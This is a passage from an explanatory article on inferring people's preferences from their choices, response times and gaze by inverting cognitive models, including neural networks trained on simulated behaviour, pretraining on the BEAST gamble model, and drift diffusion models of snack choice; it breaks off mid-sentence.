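# Inferring preferences from behaviour with neural networks trained on cognitive models

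## How preferences can be inferred by inverting a model of choice

Inverse cognitive modelling estimates what people value from what they do. It begins with a cognitive model, which is a set of equations or a computer program that takes a person's preferences and mental limits as input and produces behaviour such as choices, response times or eye movements. The method then works backwards from a real person's behaviour to the preferences that probably produced it, a step researchers call inversion. A preference, or utility, is here a number for how much a person values an option. Nobody can observe this number directly, so every estimate of it depends on the model that links it to behaviour. Much recent work uses a neural network for the inversion. Because recordings of human choices are scarce, researchers train the network largely on behaviour simulated with the model.

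Economists have long inferred consumers' preferences from their choices with the multinomial logit model, which Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s. In artificial intelligence, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, addressed the corresponding problem for an agent that acts step by step. They inferred the agent's reward function, the numerical score it is trying to maximise, from its behaviour. This is the inverse of reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and the agent learns the behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent's behaviour was optimal, which causes problems when the agent is human.

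### Why behaviour is a poor guide to preference

Suppose somebody at a canteen counter takes an apple and leaves an orange. She may like apples better, but she may also have reached without much thought, failed to notice the oranges behind the bread, or wrongly believed that the oranges were sour. Thoughtless reaching is random, so it averages out over many lunches. But if she thinks the oranges are sour, she will take the apple every day, and each lunch will make a naive observer more confident in the wrong conclusion that she likes apples better.

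Temptation can also make people's choices a misleading guide to their preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a smoker who wants to quit and regrets smoking. A program could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. Inverse reinforcement learning usually accounts for mistakes by assuming optimal choice plus some random error, but that does not work here because his errors consistently favour smoking.

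Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review for engineers, why no better theory of choice is readily available. The theory that people maximise expected utility applies to any situation, but it is false. From the 1970s on, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others documented choices that violate its axioms. The lists of biases that followed were more accurate but much harder to use, since it is difficult to know which bias will dominate in a new setting. Ho and Griffiths see resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make the best use they can of limited attention and computation, as a way to combine generality and accuracy. Such a theory still yields predictions for new situations, and an observer can derive from it what sort of mistakes to expect.

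People who are still learning pose a different problem. A newcomer to chess loses pieces, and an observer who assumed her moves were nearly optimal would infer that she wanted to lose them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose choices start out poor and improve with time. For various methods of inference, the paper either proves a guarantee of success or shows that no guarantee is possible.

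An assistant could avoid inferring preferences by copying what its user does. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* contrasts these two strategies in people who learn by watching others. Imitators learn only the other person's tendencies to act, which works well enough when both want the same things, whereas observers who infer the reasons for the actions can also learn from someone with quite different goals. Copying can also work well for machines. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This is useful when the demonstrator is an expert, but an assistant that copied the smoker would keep ordering his cigarettes even if he would rather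 quit.

### From preference to choice and back

A cognitive model specifies p(behaviour | preference), the probability that a person with a given preference behaves in a given way. Ho and Griffiths call this a forward model, and use "inverse model" for one that infers beliefs, goals and desires from actions.

For simple choices the commonest recipe is the softmax rule, which psychologists know as Luce's choice rule and economists as the logit model. If option j has utility U(j), the person chooses it with probability

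p(choose j) = exp(α U(j)) / Σ exp(α U(k)),

where the sum runs over all the options k, and α measures how reliably the person follows her utilities. At α = 0 she chooses at random; as α grows without limit she always takes the best option. With only an apple and an orange on offer, and α = 1, the chance that she takes the apple reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the utility of the apple minus the utility of the orange.

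Bayes' rule turns the model round:

p(preference | behaviour) = p(behaviour | preference) × p(preference) / p(behaviour).

Here p(preference) is the prior, the probability of each preference before anybody sees the behaviour, and the left-hand side is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The likelihood is p(behaviour | preference), read as a function of the preference. The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the preferences the person might have.

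Let d be −1, 0 or 1, each with prior probability one third. The person takes the apple.

| d (apple minus orange) | Prior | Chance of taking the apple | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The products sum to 0.50, which is the marginal likelihood, and dividing each by it gives the last column. The mean of the posterior is 0.49 − 0.18 = 0.31. One apple is weak evidence, since it leaves nearly one chance in five that the person likes oranges better. If she takes the apple again the next day, the same calculation with the squared chances gives posterior probabilities of about 0.08, 0.29 and 0.62, and the mean rises to 0.54.

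Suppose instead that half the time she doesn't notice the oranges and takes the apple because it is the only option she sees. The chance of an apple is then 0.63, 0.75 or 0.87 for the three values of d, and after a single apple the posterior is 0.28, 0.33 and 0.38, with a mean of only 0.10. The same choice now shifts the estimate only a third as far, because the model contains another explanation for it. An observer who uses the wrong one of these two models, an error statisticians call misspecification, will get the wrong estimate even if he applies Bayes' rule correctly.

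### How people infer one another's preferences

People infer each other's preferences every day, and they seem to do it in much the same way, by inverting a model of choice. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich in it. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant, but if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have just wanted the cookie.

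To see whether Bayes' rule captures these judgements, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students 47 cards. Each card showed a person's choice between bags of candy, and the chosen bag always contained a candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. About half of them did the same task with electric shocks in place of candies, and ranked the choices by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. The model added the utilities of the items in each bag, applied the softmax rule, inverted it, and ranked the cards by the posterior mean of the utility of X. Jern and colleagues did not fit the model to the students' answers. The rank correlation between the model and the students' average ranking was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks.

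Two of the cards show what the marginal likelihood contributes. The top-ranked candy card showed a person who took a single X and turned down a bag of four other candies. A card near the bottom showed a person who took a bag of four candies, including X, over a bag with one. Nearly anybody would make the second choice, whatever they thought of X, so the likelihood is about the same as the marginal likelihood, the two cancel in Bayes' rule, and the posterior stays close to the prior. When Jern and colleagues ranked the candy cards by the likelihood alone, the correlation with the students' rankings fell to −0.51. With the marginal likelihood alone, it was 0.74. In a further experiment, participants did not expect other people to be perfect maximisers, which is relevant to the noise in the softmax rule.

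People might instead infer preferences without a model of choice, using surface features such as how many candies the person gave up or whether X was in every bag. Jern and colleagues drew up ten such features and fitted weights to them on most of the cards. On the held-back cards, this formula reached an average correlation of 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverted model. With a guard against overfitting, however, the formula reached 0.88 for shocks. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings entered the analysis, a single feature did as well as the inverted model, though not always the same feature. But the feature account has no principle for deciding when the list is complete or what to do when two features conflict, whereas the inverted model settles both questions from a few assumptions about how people choose.

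An earlier paper on the same 47 choices, Jern, Lucas and Kemp's *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, raised the possibility that both accounts are true. Bayes' rule might describe which inference is correct, and the mind might carry out that inference by mapping features directly to preferences. They came to doubt this for people, because the mapping needed too many features to be plausible. Neural networks can handle many features, and the inference networks described below are direct mappings of this kind, trained on a cognitive model.

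### Adding false beliefs and temptation

The softmax rule accounts only for noise. Evans and colleagues built a model that includes other failings as well. In it, a simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. She has utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which of them are open, a level of noise, and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. If she is naive about that tendency, she takes the shortest road to the vegetarian café but goes into the donut shop on the way. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the temptation and takes a longer road that avoids the shop. Inverting the model gives a joint posterior over all these quantities, which can be used to compare the probability that she likes donuts with the probability that she likes the café but gave in to temptation.

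The inferred preference can contradict a simple count of choices. In one set of three episodes, the walker eats donuts twice and reaches the café once, by the detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A model without temptation implies that she prefers donuts, and the detour can then be explained only as chance. Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, of whom 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café, with a stated margin of 7 points either way. That margin includes an even split, so the experiment is better evidence that people do more than count choices than that they agree with the model. Agreement with human judges is also a makeshift standard, since the walker is fictional and has no true preference to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among the priorities for further work.

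They computed the posterior by brute force, allowing each unknown quantity a limited set of values and working through the combinations. This is feasible in a town with a handful of restaurants, but the number of combinations multiplies with every quantity the modeller adds. Six quantities with ten possible values each make a million combinations, and the observer must compute how probable the behaviour was under each one.

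### Training a network to do the inversion

A neural network can learn the inversion from simulated data instead. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a preference at random from the prior.
2. Run the cognitive model with this preference and record the behaviour that comes out.
3. Repeat these steps until there are enough pairs of preference and behaviour, and train a network on them, with the behaviour as input and the preference as the answer that it should return.
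4. Feed the trained network the behaviour of a real person.

Real people take part only in the last step. Simulated people are used for training because the modeller knows their preferences, having drawn them herself. When the model has several hidden quantities, such as utilities, attention and noise, she draws them jointly and trains the network to recover them jointly. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which two networks are trained together. A summary network compresses a record of any length into a fixed set of numbers, and an inference network turns these numbers into a posterior.

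The procedure needs an explicit cognitive model. Ho and Griffiths discuss an attempt to do without one, in which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained networks on the behaviour of artificial agents with varied goals and perceptual abilities, without building in a notion of rationality. The networks learned to predict what the agents would do, and to some extent handled agents with false beliefs. In other experiments, however, standard networks were weak at distinguishing what is true from what someone believes. Ho and Griffiths conclude that some prior structure about rational action is probably necessary, which a cognitive model supplies.

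What does the trained network return? That depends on how the training penalises errors. The simplest penalty is the squared difference between the network's answer and the true preference, and it makes the network return the mean of the posterior. The fruit example shows why. Simulate 300,000 people, 100,000 for each value of d. About 150,000 of them take the apple: 26,900 with d = −1, 50,000 with d = 0 and 73,100 with d = 1. The network receives the same input for all of these people, namely "apple", so it must give all of them the same answer, g. Its average penalty is

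0.18 (g + 1)² + 0.33 g² + 0.49 (g − 1)².

The penalty is 1.05 if g is 1, the most likely value, and 0.67 if g is 0. It is lowest, at 0.57, when g is 0.31, the posterior mean from the table. The posterior mean minimises the average squared error for any behaviour and any model, because that error is the sum of the variance of the posterior, which the answer does not affect, and the squared distance between the answer and the posterior mean, which training can reduce to zero.

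The network gives the Bayesian answer without applying Bayes' rule, because among the simulated people who took the apple, each preference appears in proportion to its posterior probability. The way preferences are drawn in the first step therefore sets the prior, and a modeller who draws them in other proportions will get a network that gives different answers. In *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) review these techniques, set out the general theory and caution that a real network falls somewhat short of the ideal one, either because it was trained on too few simulations or because it is not flexible enough. This shortfall is called the "amortisation gap".

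### Returning a whole posterior

The figure of 0.31 omits how uncertain the estimate is. It could describe someone who certainly has a mild liking for apples or, as here, a range of possibilities that includes a liking for oranges. The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the estimate.

A network can return the whole posterior if it has more outputs and a different penalty. In the fruit example it would have three outputs, q(−1), q(0) and q(1), which must add up to one, and the penalty for each simulated person would be −log q(d), where d is that person's true value. The penalty is small when the network gives the true value a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A network that put all its probability on d = 1 would therefore receive an infinite penalty for each of the apple-takers, about half of them, whose d is −1 or 0. The average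 penalty over the apple-takers is lowest when the three outputs match the proportions of apple-takers with each value of d, which are 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. These proportions are the posterior.

Most preferences can take any value on a scale, so three outputs are not enough. The network instead returns the parameters of a probability distribution. This may be a bell curve, described by its mean and variance, or a mixture of several. For more complicated shapes, modellers often use a normalising flow, a chain of reversible transformations that turns a simple distribution into a complex one. The penalty stays the same. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues show that minimising it amounts to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's approximation. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

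### When the training pays

Training a network would be unnecessary for apples and oranges, since the table takes a minute to work out. The method is useful when a modeller can simulate the behaviour but cannot compute its likelihood. This can easily happen when the behaviour includes more than the final choice, such as response times or eye movements. Such data are valuable because choices show the direction of a preference but little of its strength, as Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) point out in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, whereas a quick response suggests a strong preference and a slow one hesitation. A model that produces response times or eye movements usually does so through a long series of hidden steps, in which the person looks at one option, then another, and gathers a little evidence each time. A simulation follows one such series, but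 computing the probability of the behaviour means adding up all the series that could have produced it, and for many models nobody knows how to do that in reasonable time. According to *CogFormer* (2026), the posteriors of cognitive models are rarely tractable, while a simulation often takes only milliseconds. The network is therefore trained on simulations, which avoids computing the likelihood.

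The other reason to use a trained network is speed. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the classical method for difficult posteriors, explores the possible values step by step and has to start again for each new person. A network is trained in advance and can then be reused for each new person, which statisticians call amortised inference. In the applications that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues review, training takes minutes to hours, and inference is then typically at least a hundred times faster. *BayesFlow* (Radev, 2023), which describes widely used software for amortised inference, reports that one inference takes well under a second. An assistant that has to respond while its user is still deciding could hardly work without this speed, though a researcher with one data set and a likelihood she can compute gains little from it.

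The time spent on training has been falling too. An ordinary inference network works for only one cognitive model, so a psychologist who adds a parameter to the model has to simulate and train again, which can take hours or days. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, trained a single network, CogFormerV2, to handle 14.6 billion variants of three families of decision models. The variants differ in which parameters the researcher estimates and which experimental conditions affect them. Training took about a day on one graphics processor and used 192 million simulated data sets, far fewer than there are variants. The network was slightly less accurate than networks that specialise in one variant. On the best known of the three families, its typical error was 0.054 on a normalised scale, against 0.046 for the specialised networks. CogFormerV2 estimates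 quantities such as how fast a person gathers evidence and how cautious she is, rather than what she likes, but it performs the same kind of inversion.

Huang and colleagues also applied the network to human data from three laboratory tasks. The fitted models reproduced the broad pattern of choices and response times, but some observations, especially slow responses, fell outside the models' predicted range. The researchers attribute the misfit to the models rather than the network, and describe a "theory gap" between obtaining a posterior and having adequate assumptions about how people behave. More simulation cannot close this gap, because the simulated behaviour is generated from the same assumptions.

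## Choices between gambles: simulated data where human data are scarce

Simulated data inherit the cognitive model's mistakes, so researchers would rather train on human data, but they seldom have enough. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, point out that participants cost money, and that psychologists rarely know in advance which variables matter, so they run many small studies that each vary a few things. People also differ a good deal, so many of them must answer the same question before the average is stable. Psychologists typically build their models of decision-making on a few hundred data points or fewer.

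That can be enough for a cognitive model. According to Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, such a model usually has fewer than 20 adjustable parameters, while a deep network has between a thousand and a billion. A network that flexible can reproduce a small data set exactly, including its random noise, and still predict new choices badly.

An inference network also needs training pairs that match behaviour with the preferences behind it, and a log of behaviour doesn't record the preferences. A supermarket's records show that a customer bought lentils but not how much she likes them, and ten more years of receipts would not change that. Simulated data solve both the scarcity of human data and the lack of recorded preferences.

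Bourgin and colleagues tested this remedy only on the shortage of behavioural data. Their network takes the description of two gambles and predicts what share of people will choose each. It predicts choices from options, as a cognitive model does, and does not infer anyone's preferences. Because its predictions are easy to check against what people did, it offers a clean test of whether simulated data can stand in for missing human data.

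### The cognitive model behind the simulated choices

A gamble is a list of payoffs x with their probabilities p. According to expected utility theory, a person prefers the gamble with the larger Σ p u(x), where u(x) is the utility of payoff x. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, replaces this sum with Σ π(p) v(x). The function π distorts the probabilities, and v values a payoff differently depending on whether it feels like a gain or a loss.

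For their simulations Bourgin and colleagues chose a model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Ido Erev and colleagues built to predict choices across a wide range of gambles. In BEAST, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

(BEV(A) − BEV(B)) + (ST(A) − ST(B)) + e > 0.

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, and e is a random error. ST is the value she arrives at by imagining how the gamble might turn out. Her imagination is biased in four ways: she tends to assume the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, care more about whether a payoff is a gain or a loss than about its size, and avoid choices she would probably regret immediately.

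These tendencies can favour opposite choices. One gamble in the experiments paid 1 with probability 0.6, 44 or 48 with probability 0.1 each, and 50 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 19.8. A person who expects the worst payoff values it at 1, and one who treats the four payoffs as equally likely values it at 35.75. If the alternative were 25 for certain, only the person who ignores the probabilities would gamble. BEAST combines such considerations and predicts the proportion of people who take each option.

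### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The human data come from two public competitions, held in 2015 and 2018. Contestants predicted the proportion of participants who chose gamble A in each problem. The 2015 data cover 90 problems and the 2018 data cover 210. Participants faced each problem in five blocks of trials, and each block counted as a separate data point, giving 450 for 2015 and 1,050 for 2018.

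Bourgin and colleagues sampled about 100,000 new problems of the 2015 type and 85,000 of the 2018 type, leaving out any that appeared in the competitions, and ran BEAST on all of them. They pretrained a three-layer network to reproduce BEAST's predictions from the raw descriptions of the gambles. They then fine-tuned the network on the human choices, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network's weights) a thousand times smaller. They call the pretrained network a "cognitive model prior" because it serves as the prior does in Bayes' rule.

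The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted proportions on the competitions' test problems, multiplied by 100.

| Method | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, human data only | 7.39 | – |
| Best other machine learning method, human data only | 5.52 | – |
| BEAST alone | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Machine learning with inputs derived from theory (best result) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
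| Network pretrained on BEAST, then fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Taking the square roots of these figures gives typical errors in the predicted proportion of about 27 percentage points for a network trained only on the 2015 human data, 10 for BEAST and 7 for the pretrained network. On the 2018 data, the pretrained network's squared error was 31 per cent below BEAST's and 16 per cent below that of the winning entry, which Bourgin and colleagues had also submitted. Other researchers had already improved on BEAST in 2015 by giving its components to a learning algorithm as extra inputs. That method requires someone to decide how to divide the theory into components, whereas pretraining needs only the theory's predictions.

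### How the gain depends on the amount of human data

The competitions' test sets are small enough for chance to affect the results. When Bourgin and colleagues drew random samples of 210 problems from a much larger collection, BEAST's error varied widely between samples. They had gathered this collection, choices13k, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. It contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 participants per problem, and made it possible to measure how much pretraining helps with different amounts of human data. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on growing shares of the rest, with and without pretraining on BEAST.

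| Share of the training problems | Number of problems (approx.) | Reduction in squared error from pretraining (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.3 |
| 4% | 400 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.002 |

With about 100 problems, pretraining cut the error from 3.9 to 1.6. With about 400, the pretrained network reached 1.38, slightly better than the 1.41 that a random forest, the best method other than a neural network, achieved with all 10,400. With all 10,400 problems, the networks with and without pretraining were practically level, at 0.945 and 0.947, although the pretrained one needed fewer passes through the data. Pretraining on a cognitive model therefore mostly substitutes for human data, and it becomes less useful as more human data become available.

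Bourgin and colleagues drew the choices13k problems from the same synthetic set that they used for pretraining, so the pretrained network had presumably learned BEAST's answers to the problems on which they later tested it. Its advantage could be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of gamble. The human proportions are also uncertain by up to 12.5 percentage points, because only 16 people answered each problem. Some of the remaining error at the bottom of the table is probably sampling noise that no network could predict, which would make any two good networks look alike.

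### Why pretraining works, and when it should fail

A network without pretraining starts with random weights, so a few hundred human answers constrain its predictions at a few hundred points and leave them almost free everywhere else. A pretrained network starts with roughly the same predictions as BEAST for every problem, including those that nobody has been asked. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights where people's choices differ from BEAST's predictions. Since the same weights serve all problems, a correction learned on one gamble carries over to similar ones. The small learning rate keeps the network close to BEAST where there are no human data.

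How close the network should stay to the cognitive model depends on how much human data is available. Suppose 70 per cent of people would take a certain gamble and the cognitive model predicts 60 per cent, a squared error of 0.01. A survey of four people has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4, or 0.0525, so the model is more accurate on average. A weighted average of the two, with 16 per cent of the weight on the survey and 84 per cent on the model, lowers the expected error to 0.0084. If the survey covers 100 people, its expected error falls to 0.0021, and the best average puts 83 per cent of the weight on the survey. The model then adds little, as BEAST did at the bottom of the table.

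Suppose the model is poor and predicts 20 per cent. If a researcher with four people in her survey still gave it 84 per cent of the weight, her expected error would be 0.178, more than three times that of the survey alone. If she had known how poor the model was, she would have given it 17 per cent of the weight, and it would have done no harm. A bad cognitive model should therefore do harm when the network stays closer to it than its accuracy justifies, either because there are too few human data or because fine-tuning changes the network's weights too little. With plentiful data and thorough fine-tuning, a bad model mainly wastes computing.

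Bourgin and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether expected utility or prospect theory would have worked as well as BEAST, and they did not test a poor model. BEAST was a favourable choice, because most kinds of behaviour have no theory as good. It already predicted choices between these gambles to within about 10 percentage points, and no other theory from psychology or behavioural economics reached the top ten in the 2015 competition.

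Researchers can test whether pretraining has hurt a network's predictions of choices between gambles by comparing it with a network that was not pretrained, using human choices held back from training. The same test of an inference network would require knowing people's true preferences. Without that knowledge, an error in the cognitive model passes directly into the estimates, a problem discussed in the section on wrong preferences.

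### Large choice datasets

Data on human choices are much less scarce than they were in 2019. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and transcribed each participant's session into plain English. They used this dataset, Psych-101, to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 to predict each response from everything before it in the session. The resulting model, Centaur, was also pretrained before it was fine-tuned, but on ordinary text instead of choices simulated from a theory.

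Centaur gave the responses of new participants a typical probability of 0.64, compared with 0.56 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.57 for a set of specialised cognitive models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each participant using their earlier choices. This probably matters especially for gambles, since participants faced each problem several times and someone who has just chosen A may well choose A again. On choices13k and the 2018 competition data, Llama did better than the cognitive model even without fine-tuning.

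Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen language models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. A model with 600 million parameters matched Centaur on new participants when fine-tuning could adjust enough weights. Fine-tuning mattered about ten times as much as model size. Each doubling of the number of participants helped less than the last, and Oh and Gobet conclude that more participants of the same kind would add little.

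On eighteen new experiments from outside Psych-101, however, only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models predicted better than the best language model without fine-tuning, and the larger models predicted clearly better than the smaller ones. These models lack variety in their training tasks, but Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every training set, so they could not measure how much a wider variety would help.

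They also tested whether such models merely continue the pattern of a participant's earlier choices and ignore the options. In 27 experiments they replaced the details of the options and outcomes with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and the predictions fell below chance. The models evidently use the details. But they had been trained on complete transcripts, so the altered ones must have been unlike their training data, and the drop does not show how well a model trained on earlier choices alone could have predicted.

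Centaur can generate plausible choices, but it is poorly suited to replace the cognitive model as the source of simulated people for an inference network. A modeller who runs BEAST or a softmax rule sets the hidden quantities herself, such as how much a simulated person likes lentils. Centaur has no such parameter, so its simulated choices, like supermarket receipts, come without the preferences behind them. Oh and Gobet make the related point that models of this kind commit to no mechanism and don't explain how a choice comes about.

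### Data that are still scarce

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, have since released a successor, Psych-201, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Its experiments include choices between foods and between lotteries, and many records include the participant's age, nationality or questionnaire results. When Binz and colleagues added these details to the prompts of various language models, the models' predictions of individual responses barely changed. This may be because the models had not been trained to use such details, but for now a description of a person is a poor substitute for their behaviour as evidence of what they want.

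Both datasets consist of text, and the 2025 paper acknowledges a bias against experiments that cannot be expressed in language. Nearly four million response times are available for part of Psych-101, and Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it. Neither paper describes any records of gaze. A single choice between two snacks can involve a series of fixations, each with a position and a duration, and recording them requires an eye tracker. The work on food choices described below therefore pretrains its network on simulated gaze.

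Another gap is that each participant in either dataset appears in only one experiment, as Oh and Gobet note, so nobody can check with these data whether a preference inferred from a person's gambles predicts what she does in a different task.

Data that pair behaviour with preferences are the scarcest of all. The human half of Bourgin and colleagues' training was straightforward because people's choices were the correct outputs. To fine-tune an inference network in the same way, a researcher needs to know how much each participant values each option. Researchers usually substitute participants' own ratings, for example by having them rate every snack on a scale before they choose between any of them. Ratings are imperfect, since people use scales differently and may not give the same answer twice. They also have to come from the same people whose choices and gaze the researcher records, so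 researchers cannot get them from the millions of choices already collected.

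## Food choices: a model that simulates where people look

Two laboratory experiments with snack foods recorded each participant's gaze, choices and ratings. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) reports the first, which tested 39 Caltech students after three hours without food. The students rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat each one at the end of the session. They then made 100 choices between two snacks they had rated zero or higher, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 50 times a second. At the end, each student ate the snack they had chosen on one randomly drawn trial, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. *Multialternative drift-diffusion model predicts the relationship between visual fixations and choice* (Krajbich and Rangel, 2011) reports the second experiment,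 which offered three snacks at a time.

In the first experiment, the students took the higher-rated snack only 78 per cent of the time. Some of their departures from the ratings followed a pattern. When two snacks had the same rating, they more often chose the one they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last.

### The attentional drift diffusion model

To explain these patterns, Krajbich and colleagues proposed the attentional drift diffusion model. In an ordinary drift diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about which of two options is better until the balance of evidence reaches a threshold. The attentional version gives less weight to the option she is not looking at. The balance V starts at zero, and every millisecond it changes by

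d (r_left − θ r_right) + noise, while she looks left, and

d (θ r_left − r_right) + noise, while she looks right.

She takes the left snack if V reaches 1 and the right one if it reaches −1. Here r is a snack's rating, d sets how fast V changes, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the rating of the snack she isn't looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference. The best fit to the whole group had θ = 0.3 and d = 0.0002. Fits to individual students gave an average θ of 0.52, and 35 of the 39 had a value below 1.

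Suppose the left snack has a rating of 4 and the right one a rating of 6. With the group's parameter values, V drifts towards the left threshold by 0.44 per second while she looks left, and towards the right threshold by 0.96 per second while she looks right. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.63 over one second. She usually chooses the higher-rated snack, but she can choose the lower-rated one if she looks at it for a long time and the noise happens to favour it.

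The model does not explain where she looks. To simulate a choice, Krajbich and colleagues sent the first fixation to the left 74 per cent of the time, as in the data, and then alternated between the snacks. They drew the length of each fixation from the recorded ones, taking into account how far apart the two ratings were but not which was higher. They had some reason for ignoring which snack was rated higher, because in the two-snack data the first fixation was about equally likely to land on either the better or the worse snack, and fixations in the middle of a trial lasted only about 11 milliseconds longer for each point by which the snack in view was rated above the other.

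In such a model, gaze mainly helps an observer to interpret the choice. *GLAMbox* (Molter, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler relative of the model that replaces the sequence of fixations with the share of time spent looking at each item. Suppose a person discounts one item to 0.3 of its value while she looks at another. A snack that she rates 5 and looks at for 70 per cent of the time then has an average weight of 5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 3.95, while a snack that she rates 6 and looks at for the other 30 per cent has a weight of only 3.06. An observer who knows how she divided her gaze should therefore treat a choice of the first snack as weak evidence that she prefers it, but a choice of the second as strong evidence.

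### Looking as a way of finding out

In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) use the hypothesis of resource rationality to explain why people look where they do. In their account, a person looks at a snack to find out how much she wants it. Looking takes effort, so she looks where doing so is most likely to improve her choice.

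In their model each item has a true value u, which the chooser does not know. Her belief about it is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and precision λ, where precision is one divided by the variance. Every tenth of a second she receives a sample x of the item she is looking at, equal to u plus random noise with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule her belief about that item becomes

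λ_new = λ + 1/σ²

μ_new = (λ μ + x/σ²) / λ_new

and her beliefs about the other items stay as they were.

Callaway and colleagues suggest these samples come from memory and imagination. The samples don't come from looking at the packet, since people recognise a familiar chocolate bar long before they decide whether they want it. Gaze still matters because the model assumes people are thinking about whatever they are looking at.

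This example measures value in standard deviations of the snacks' values, each about two and a half points on the rating scale. The fitted σ is then 2.60, so 1/σ² is 0.148 and one sample is very noisy. The chooser starts with μ = 0 and λ = 1. A single sample of 2 raises her precision to 1.148 and her estimate to 0.296/1.148, or about 0.26. Ten samples averaging 2, which take one second, raise the precision to 2.48 and the estimate to about 1.19. The estimate remains well below 2 because ten noisy samples do not outweigh the prior by much. Each sample also counts for less than the one before. The first closes 13 per cent of the gap between her estimate and the sample, and the eleventh closes only 6 per cent.

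When she stops looking, she takes the item with the highest μ. Her payoff is

u(chosen item) − total cost of looking,

where each sample costs 0.00373 and each shift of gaze to another item costs a further 0.00995, according to the fit. One second of looking at a single snack therefore costs 0.037, or about a tenth of a rating point. A shift of gaze costs as much as another 0.27 seconds of looking.

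### When more looking is worth its cost

Another sample is worth taking only if it might change the choice. Callaway and colleagues measure its worth by the value of computation (VOC). The VOC is the expected value of the item she will choose if she takes the sample and then continues optimally, minus both the cost of this and all later samples and the value of the item that now looks best. Stopping has a VOC of zero, so the optimal policy is to look at the item with the highest VOC and to stop when no item's VOC is positive.

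After looking at the first snack for a second, the chooser values it at 1.19. She has not looked at the second, so her estimate of its value is still 0, with a standard deviation of 1. There is a 12 per cent chance that the second snack is worth more than 1.19, and learning its exact value would improve her choice by 0.057 on average. But a single sample would have to come out above 9.3 to change her mind, so it would improve her choice by less than 0.0001 on average, while the model deducts 0.014 for the sample and the shift of gaze. Ten samples would improve her choice by 0.020 on average, but the deduction would be 0.047. She could reduce the deduction by stopping early if the first samples were low, but she should probably take the first snack without looking at the second.

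Finding the exact optimum means weighing every series of samples that might follow. With two items this is possible. Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021), in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, solved a similar model almost exactly by dividing the possible beliefs into a grid. They also let the chooser receive samples from the item outside her gaze, and found that the model fitted best when these carried almost no information. With three items, however, a belief consists of three means and three precisions, and a grid in six dimensions is too large. Callaway and colleagues therefore approximated the VOC of looking at an item by

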